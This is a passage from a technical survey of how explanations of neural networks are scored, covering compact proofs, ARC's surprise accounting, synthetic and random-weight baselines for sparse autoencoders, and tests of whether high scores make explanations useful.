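| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column gives the number of quantities one would still have to measure to describe the model's behavior if the structure used in the proof is right. Proofs that leave fewer of these dimensions unexplained tend to be shorter, as expected if understanding shortens proofs. Gross and colleagues also compared models using proofs of the same length that treat attention as depending on a single direction. The guarantees were tighter for models in which this is closer to true.

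### Why short proofs give weak guarantees

The real accuracy hardly differs between these rows, but the guarantee falls from 99.9% to 31.6%. Gross and colleagues compare a proof to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to whatever values do the most damage, instead of to zero or an average.

Suppose one part of a model adds y to the right answer's logit and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from −10 to 10. Together they contribute nothing, but a proof that saves time by examining each part separately must assume the worst case of −10 from each, or −20 in total. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the share of the second part that varies with y into the first before bounding either. This raised the sub-cubic proof's guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% while keeping its length about the same.

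Often no such trick is available. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the largest component of the product is about 620 times as large as the next. Keeping only this component reduces accuracy only slightly. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would make the proof shorter, but the proof would then have to assume that the four small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

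The gap grows with the number of errors. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, while the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why a network's errors don't accumulate, which would make this a lasting obstacle for larger models. They also concede that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into their models, and that they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying.

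### Judging rival explanations

Proofs have been more informative where researchers disagreed about how a network works. Chughtai and colleagues used matrix representations to explain networks that learn group operations. Stander and colleagues (2024) later proposed instead that each neuron in these networks responds identically to all members of certain subsets of the group, called cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed and used proofs to compare their own explanation with the coset account.

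For permutations of five objects, the new explanation centers on five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Applying a permutation's matrix to these vectors only rearranges them. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of vectors, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. The neurons' combined output depends only on how a candidate answer relates to the correct one, so the circuit treats all inputs alike.

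This also explains a puzzling feature of weak universality, that networks learn some representations more often than others even when the matrices have the same size. Another four-dimensional representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons, and networks learn it less often. The number of vectors predicts how often networks learn each representation, but the size of the matrices does not.

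To turn an explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that performs four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the idealized network's right answer is ahead of the runner-up on each input.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than that difference.

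The real network must be correct on every input counted in the last step. A false explanation cannot raise the guaranteed accuracy above the true accuracy, because it produces an idealized network that differs too much from the real one.

They applied this to 100 networks, all with perfect accuracy. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds. Its guarantee averaged 50.4%, but about half the networks had guarantees near 100% and most of the others had 0%. On inspection, 55 networks fit the explanation, and their average guarantee was 91.7%. In the other 45, some pairs of vectors had no neuron, or the neurons did not fit together as the explanation requires. From the proofs, the researchers therefore learned that they did not fully understand some of the networks.

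The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. This is weak evidence against the coset account, because an explanation can be true but too incomplete to yield a guarantee, and another way of translating it into a proof might have worked better. All the networks show the coset pattern, but the account leaves too much unspecified, such as how the neurons' outputs combine.

Interventions had not revealed this gap. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' intervention experiments on a network for which the coset account cannot hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. So a tight guarantee is better evidence for an explanation than those interventions were, at least for networks small enough to allow one.

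### Surprise accounting

A proof's length is counted in operations and its tightness in percentages, so the two can't be added. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has proposed counting both in bits and dropping the requirement of proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that guarantees for large networks are unrealistic, because a proof has to rule out every accidental interaction between parts, and it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random immediately gives that answer.

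A heuristic explanation works the same way. Researchers assume that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, make a best guess, and revise it if they find more structure. ARC produced such an explanation for the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Because ARC estimated the error terms instead of assuming the worst, its estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

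ARC measures the quality of an explanation by how surprising the behavior remains:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been otherwise. The second part measures how unlikely the behavior would still be by chance, given the explanation.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

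ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed two separate halves, each a tree of seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the two results. NOT gates sit on some of the wires. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

**No explanation.** Each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the behavior carries 256 bits of surprise.

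**The final gate is an OR.** It could have been an AND, so specifying it takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits. The total is 107.25 bits.

**The NOT gates follow a pattern.** Every wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs that carry the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Specifying the NOT gates therefore takes one bit per pair, or 15 bits in total.

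The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. Partners are always opposite at the inputs, so their correlation there is −1. The opposition persists if two partner gates are of different types, one AND and one OR, and disappears if they are the same type. Nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the gate types, so the explanation treats them as random, and the correlation halves at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The chance that both inputs to the final OR are FALSE is then 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 21.9%, so the chance of TRUE rises to 78.1%. This leaves 91.17 bits, and adding the 16 bits used so far brings the total to 107.17.

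**Partner gates always have different types.** Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Noting this for seven pairs takes 7 bits. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, and "X or not X" is always true, so no surprise remains. The total is 23 bits.

| What the explanation includes | Explanation | Left open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
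| Pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates is true and makes up 15 of the 23 bits in the final explanation, but finding it improves the score by only 0.08 bits. A researcher guided only by the total would probably have dropped it. The first observation, that the circuit ends in an OR gate, achieves 64% of the possible reduction from 256 bits to 23, but explains almost nothing about why the circuit always outputs TRUE. The score clearly identifies the complete explanation but is a poor guide to progress toward it. The same could be true of any coverage measure if a behavior depends on several facts that explain little on their own.

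In this case, 23 bits is also the least anyone should expect. The person who built the circuit chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. Given the top half, these last two steps fixed 23 yes-or-no choices. ARC proposes as a general test that if an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of selection that went into producing the behavior, there is no reason to look for a better explanation.

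### How this differs from choosing the simplest model

Statisticians have long used description length to choose between models of a dataset. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, this method would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. It describes the data perfectly in almost no bits, but contains no information about the circuit that produced them. Surprise accounting takes the original circuit as given and evaluates explanations of why it behaves as it does.

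The same distinction applies to neural networks. A short program that finds the largest of four numbers reproduces nearly all the behavior of Gross and colleagues' transformers, and it would do so equally well if the transformers worked some other way. Description-length SAEs fall in between. They describe real activity inside the network, but the latents that give the shortest code may not be the ones the later layers use.

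### What the count depends on

Noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit only because ARC assumes that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. This assumed range of alternatives is called the reference class, and the choice is arbitrary. If gates could be of four equally likely types, noticing the OR would take 2 bits and matching the seven pairs would take 14, so the full explanation would take 31 bits instead of 23.

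The choice of reference class hardly matters for a toy circuit, because the full explanation scores best either way. But nobody knows what the natural alternatives to a neural network's weights are, and two reasonable reference classes could rank two incomplete explanations differently. ARC has not solved this problem. The other methods depend on similar choices, though less visibly. The number of bits for an SAE depends on the precision of the strengths and the code for naming latents, and the length of a proof depends on which operations are counted.

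Once the reference class is fixed, a lookup table is a bad explanation only if another explanation has lower total surprise. If a network has memorized facts that follow no pattern, a table of those facts may have the lowest total, and ARC accepts it as good enough. If the network generalizes, a shorter explanation with a lower total should exist. Accepting the table seems right for a network that has memorized telephone numbers, although a person who reads it learns only the numbers.

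A measure that counts only the length of a description, and not the time it takes to unpack, can reward one that explains very little. The board-game program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so in principle the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed are enough to recreate its network exactly. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher points out that this description is far shorter than the weights. But it doesn't explain how the finished network chooses a move, and someone would have to repeat the training to use it. The researcher suggests that a proper explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

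### Concision as one virtue among several

Philosophers of science usually judge explanations by several virtues. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) applies this approach to interpretability. It credits compact proofs with many of these virtues because precise explanations allow tighter bounds, the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity, and an explanation generally has to describe causes inside the model to yield a useful guarantee.

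An explanation can be concise without having the other virtues, so concision can't stand in for all of them. A general-purpose compression program can shrink a record of a network's outputs without identifying any cause of them. Two explanations can have the same total length even though only one correctly predicts what happens when researchers ablate a component. A vague explanation takes fewer bits to state, but it may require more bits to specify the behavior it leaves open, depending on which behavior researchers decided to count.

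Compact proofs meet the causal requirement better than description-length SAEs because they work from the weights. A proof that misdescribes the weights gets a worse guarantee, whereas an SAE can compress activity that the model never uses. None of the three methods measures whether people can understand the result. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, which describes its work in 2025, says that the explanations ARC hopes for may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, and that an algorithm would read them instead.

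### From counting bits to competing with sampling

ARC still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding, but by 2025 it had turned to a more practical standard. A good explanation should let an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, for the same amount of compute. If N random runs give an average squared error of

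variance of the output / N

then the algorithm should do at least as well in roughly the time of N runs. ARC calls the conjecture that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. The explanation may not be much longer than the network's weights. It also has to work for a randomly chosen question from a large family, since otherwise it could simply state the answer.

The algorithm must be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For example, suppose the estimate based on the known structure is an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 tested inputs. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would use the observed outputs for those 100 inputs and keep its estimate of 0 for all the others until an explanation justified changing it.

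Even with this restriction, using structure can greatly reduce the work needed to estimate a probability. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, while about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. The new standard also avoids the choice of a reference class, since researchers can measure error and compute directly. However, it relies on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not managed to define formally.

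ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how demanding both standards are. It contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC's researchers fully explained a 10-parameter network that does this for two numbers and makes about one error in 13,000. They checked 14 facts about its weights (14 bits), compared two coefficients in each of four regions of the input (4 bits), and found that the coefficients were nearly equal in two more regions (22 bits). The total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization that training applied.

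ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand a 32-parameter network for three numbers, but they failed to explain a 432-parameter network for ten. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons compute, including one that tracks the largest number seen up to the step before last. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand, which was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But most of the other neurons have many strong connections, and the small errors in the description of each neuron add up. ARC counts the explanation as incomplete because it doesn't yield a good estimate of the network's accuracy. Many of the circuits in earlier sections would fail the same test, since researchers know what their parts do but have not derived the model's accuracy from them.

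The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives an algorithm for MLPs with random weights. It starts from the known input distribution and calculates each layer's averages, variances and some higher-order statistics from those of the previous layer, without running the network. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons across a ten-million-fold range of compute. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the operations, but it was often slower in practice because nobody had optimized the code.

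Trained networks are harder because training can make particular higher-order statistics important, and the algorithm doesn't identify which ones to track. These methods also break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve on them. ARC has promised at least $100,000 in prizes, and the contest is limited to random networks for now.

ARC's best guess about trained networks also involves compression. The idea is to describe a distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. That description would capture the structure that training added, and the methods for random networks might then apply. The researcher who wrote the 2026 overview calls many of these ideas half-baked and says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director considers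 it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but gives less than even odds to the riskier bet that finding them is not much harder than training the networks.

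## Testing the scores against known answers and random baselines

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a language model, so researchers cannot check directly whether a high-scoring explanation is correct. Instead, they can test the scores by building data or networks whose mechanisms they already know and seeing whether high-scoring explanations match them. They can also give a method something meaningless, or prevent it from learning properly, and see whether its score drops.

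### Recovering features known in advance

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. Each sample is a sum

x = b₁c₁v₁ + b₂c₂v₂ + b₃c₃v₃ + …

where v is a feature's direction, c its strength, and b is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. About 20 features are active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so their size and sparsity matched the truth. For each true feature, the researchers found the latent with the most similar direction.

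They compared four SAE designs: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK works like TopK but fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents. Each group has to reconstruct the activity using only its own latents, which encourages the smallest group to learn general features.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about one sample in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7 to 9%, mostly those that were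 active most often.

Frequent features dominate explained variance because a feature contributes to it roughly in proportion to how often it is active. The frequencies in this experiment are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale covering 4.3 powers of ten, so the commonest fraction q of the features accounts for about 1 − 10^(−4.3q) of all activations:

| Commonest features | Share of all activations |
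|---|---|
| 8% | 55% |
| 25% | 92% |
| 43% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 99.3% |

An SAE that missed the rarer half of the features would lose less than 1% of the variance, so training does little to make it learn them.

The 67% in the first version is probably due to the size of the dictionary. Frequency can't explain it, because all features were equally common. Any 20 fixed directions in 100 dimensions capture about 20% of the variance, but an SAE can choose a different 20 out of 3,200 for every sample, so it can find a fairly good combination even if none of its directions is a true feature. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit allows fewer such combinations.

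### When the features are related

Unlike the features in this experiment, real features are rarely independent. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features had correlations and a hierarchy in which, for instance, "golden retriever" could be active only when "dog" was. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. SAEs trained on real models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

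Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. The SAEs were apparently using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

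Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark, with targets of 20 and 100 active latents. Explained variance and feature recovery gave almost the same ranking of the eight resulting SAEs (a rank correlation of 0.98, from their figures). Explained variance can therefore help rank some SAEs even when its level is misleading. The lowest-ranked SAE explained 77% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.31. It was a Matryoshka SAE, the design Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, so neither result settles which design is better.

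No design recovered the features perfectly in either study, even though every feature was a direction, as SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to the SAEs and how they are trained. Dorrell (2026) offers a more specific reason in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proving that the best dictionary under the usual training objective never contains a feature that is active only when another feature is. "Golden retriever" is such a feature, as are about two-thirds of the features in SynthSAEBench. If his result applies here, even an SAE that perfectly optimized its training objective would learn something other than the true features.

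### Scoring a perfect dictionary

With synthetic data, researchers can also build a perfect dictionary and check whether it scores best on the usual benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) does this for three scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. It compares 35 trained SAEs with an "oracle" whose 4,096 latents were true features with exactly the right strengths.

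Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to recognize a property, such as the language of a text, from a few latents. In the synthetic version, the property is whether a known feature, or a combination of features, is active. The probing score generally rose with feature recovery but reached its maximum early. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting single features in its range, although their recovery scores were only 0.56 to 0.79.

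Another score, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as one between being a doctor and being a man. Researchers ablate the latents for the unwanted property and measure how much of the bias disappears. The oracle ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on this test. When Chanin ablated 500 latents instead of the usual 10, SAEs with better feature recovery tended to score worse.

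Targeted probe perturbation measures whether ablating the latents for one class, such as a profession, damages that class's classifier more than the other classifiers. At the usual setting, the score was essentially uncorrelated with feature recovery. When Chanin ablated 50 or more latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the score fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. He recommends abandoning both ablation scores.

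The synthetic data involves no words and no language model, so he could not use it to test scores for written descriptions or for changing a model's answers. Korznikov and colleagues tested both kinds of score by deliberately weakening SAEs on real models.

### SAEs with frozen parts

They trained ordinary SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active per token, and compared them with three restricted versions:

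- **Frozen decoder:** Each latent keeps its random starting direction, but the encoder learns when the latent should be active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** Each latent keeps a random pattern of responses, and training adjusts only its threshold and its output direction.

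If the usual scores reflect meaningful learned features, the ordinary SAEs should do much better than all three. The main results were:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability score, GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict which of 100 passages would activate the latent. For the editing score, the researchers transferred latent strengths from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

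The table's figures come from different restricted versions. The 0.69 for probing comes from a frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing. The 0.73 for editing comes from a soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing. Across three layers in two models, the ordinary SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The ordinary SAEs therefore have an advantage, but it is often small for probing and editing.

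The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions have a typical similarity of about 0.02. A latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to it, so it can move a long way toward a feature that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits:

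| Required similarity to starting direction | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SAE) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Letting each direction turn by up to 18 degrees, the limit in the fourth row, closes three-quarters of the editing gap between a fully frozen decoder and an ordinary SAE. This fits the paper's hypothesis that SAEs get much of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. But it means the adjustments matter, so the strong soft-frozen results don't show that random directions are enough on their own.

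Probing hardly depends on the limit because it uses only the latents' strengths, and the encoder that produces them is free to learn in every row. The version with a frozen encoder scored 0.64 on probing, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of random latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance, and the test selects the best match. The interpretability score did separate this version from the others, since only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

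The editing results for the other two layers are weaker evidence. Ordinary SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 there, but one restricted SAE that reconstructed nothing and had latents useless for probing still scored 0.485. An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, because it fails to change the intended fact but preserves all the others. A small gap on these layers may therefore mean only that neither kind of SAE edits the model well.

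Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs. A trained SAE could have much better features than a frozen one, and these tests might not detect the difference. Frozen SAEs are therefore most useful as a baseline. A trained SAE's interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence that training improved its features if a frozen SAE scores 0.87, and much stronger evidence if the frozen SAE scores 0.60.

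### SAEs on untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a further control, they replaced each token's vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that even two occurrences of the same token had unrelated vectors.

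A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and then tried to pick out the tokens that activated them. For the largest Pythia model, the description scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider for small models. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random weights. Loss recovered can't be compared in the same way, because a random model predicts text badly whether or not an SAE replaces its activity.

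A random transformer can produce describable latents because text has structure. Each word appears in only a small share of positions, and a random network still turns the same word into similar activity each time. An SAE can then learn a latent for that word, and such a latent is easy to describe and recognize. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents become more abstract, while latents in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

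The descriptions of these latents may be accurate, but they describe the text rather than anything the model learned. The average description score cannot distinguish trained models from random ones, though the two may still contain different features. The spread over tokens can distinguish them, as can stability across seeds, which Gerasimov and colleagues found to be much lower for a GPT-2 with random weights.

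### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 1,000 places and accepts any result that noise would produce 5% of the time, about 50 will pass by chance.

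The paper reproduces the problem in a copy of BERT, an early language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. Some components of its activity correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier could predict which it was better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the weak correlations, but it does not help when a result is clearly better than guessing and no better than the same analysis would give on a random network.

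Researchers can test a score by repeating the whole analysis on networks with random weights and counting how many score at least as well as the trained one. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the conventional 0.05 significance level, because the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, if the trained network beats them all. Researchers can also randomize a single block or use a partly trained model, depending on which simpler explanation they want to rule out. For circuits, Li and Subramani used a similar baseline by ablating random sets of components.

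According to the paper, passing such a test is a low bar, because a trained network may score clearly better than every random one and still have several incompatible explanations that fit it equally well.

### Many perfect explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough for them to check nearly every possible explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It perfectly computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

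Researchers can explain a network by finding a circuit and then working out what its parts do, or by starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches.

An exhaustive search removed every possible combination of neurons and connections, tested what was left, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. All 85 have perfect faithfulness, so that score can't be used to choose between them.

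**Several readings of one circuit.** They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If any activity above 0 counts as "on", the neuron computes OR. If only activity above 1 counts, it computes AND. Either reading is acceptable as long as the later neurons have readings that fit it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

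Several algorithms can compute XOR. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same output but use different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and tested two. To test an algorithm, they matched its intermediate steps to groups of neurons, replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

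The last result is the most troubling because interventions of this kind are supposed to reveal which algorithm a network uses. The total of 45,543 is less informative, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and a perfect circuit with a superfluous connection can count as another perfect circuit. There is more than one genuinely different account of how the network computes XOR, but there must be far fewer than 45,543.

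As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. The number fell as a network had to compute more functions at once, up to about four, probably because this left it with less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, enumerating circuits was feasible only in the last few layers, which contained 3,209 of them.

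These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so a language model that does many tasks might allow fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because several can be equally simple, and one extra node is a poor reason to reject an explanation that uses a completely different algorithm.

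### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone with a practical purpose who can use an explanation to correctly predict what a network will do and work out how to change it may not care that another explanation works equally well. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions.

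This is a good reply as long as the explanations agree wherever someone wants to use them. The two versions of mechanics agree in every case, but circuits may agree only on the inputs that researchers tested. Many of Drori's pronoun circuits worked on the original prompts but failed on new ones that the full model could handle. Uniqueness also matters more for some claims than for others. Finding 3,209 circuits may undermine the claim that a model distinguishes zeros from ones through one particular neuron, but it doesn't undermine the claim that the model can distinguish them.

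*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar practical view but asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, and to report every explanation that fits rather than an arbitrary one. More varied interventions can reduce the number of explanations that answer every question perfectly, because two explanations that predict the same result for one ablation may predict different results for another. Asking fewer questions leaves that number the same or increases it.

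### What each kind of result supports

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out which conclusions different kinds of evidence allow. They first note that any result depends partly on how researchers obtained it, as with the frozen SAEs, where the gap depended on the test. They also treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Finding interpretable latents with an SAE does not show that the model computes with them, since other sets of features may describe the same activity.

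If a classifier can predict a review's sentiment from a few latents, the information is present, but the model may never use it. The random BERT had no learned computation that could use it. If removing the information changes the model's answers, that is evidence that the model does use it.

Even then, the role of the removed part remains unclear. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, whose song is disrupted when one brain region is suddenly silenced but recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss evidently disturbs other regions, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the silenced region contributes. Backup heads in GPT-2 cause the opposite error, making the name movers look almost unnecessary. To establish a part's role, researchers have to predict which later parts should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

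Researchers can know what every part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. Two parts might do the same job independently, or each might need the other. To find out, researchers may have to disable them separately and together. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking what stays the same across seeds, tasks and models, because it may be a better unit of explanation than the parts that change. One of their examples is the region spanned by the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied.

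## Testing whether high scores make explanations useful

Practical tasks are another way to check coverage scores. If the scores track understanding, higher-scoring explanations should be more useful for detecting a property of a text, steering a model's answers, removing some of its knowledge or finding a hidden flaw. Researchers have mostly run such tests on SAEs. Some compared SAEs with one another to see whether better reconstruction makes them more useful. Others compared SAEs with simple methods that don't explain the model.

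### Whether better reconstruction makes SAEs more useful

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them in eight ways. The main comparisons used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of up to 65,000 latents and between 20 and 1,000 latents active per token. Six of the scores have already come up: loss recovered, the quality of written descriptions, probing, causal editing and the two ablation scores. The other two are:

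- **Unlearning:** Researchers find latents that are active on biology texts but rarely on ordinary ones, and force them to negative values whenever they activate. The model should then do worse on questions about dangerous biology but not on other subjects.
- **Absorption:** A latent for "starts with S" might respond to 95% of such words and miss the rest, because latents for particular words have taken over its job. The score measures how often this happens.

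Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activity somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs of equal sparsity. But with 40 to 200 active latents, they had the best results on five of the eight scores: absorption, probing, editing and both ablation scores. Larger dictionaries recovered more of the loss and had latents that were easier to describe, but in most designs they also had more absorption and did worse at removing a spurious association. Large differences in reconstruction agreed better with the other scores. The original ReLU design recovered the least loss and also did worst on absorption, editing and the ablation scores.

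Two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs are on the ablation scores that Chanin recommends abandoning, which weakens the case for them. The practical scores are also noisy. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each and computed 34 scores for them. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the four variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Small gains in reconstruction might therefore bring small practical gains that these tests can't detect.

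Probing on a much larger collection of datasets was the most reliable practical score in that audit. The collection comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which used it to compare eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

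### Detecting a known property

The standard tool for detecting a property is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a layer's activity. A probe can also take an SAE's latents as input. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to help when training data are scarce or unreliable, because a classifier built from meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

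They tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. They scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For each task, they picked the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the candidates. Choosing on validation data makes this a fair test of what SAEs add, because choosing on the test data would sometimes favor SAEs by luck.

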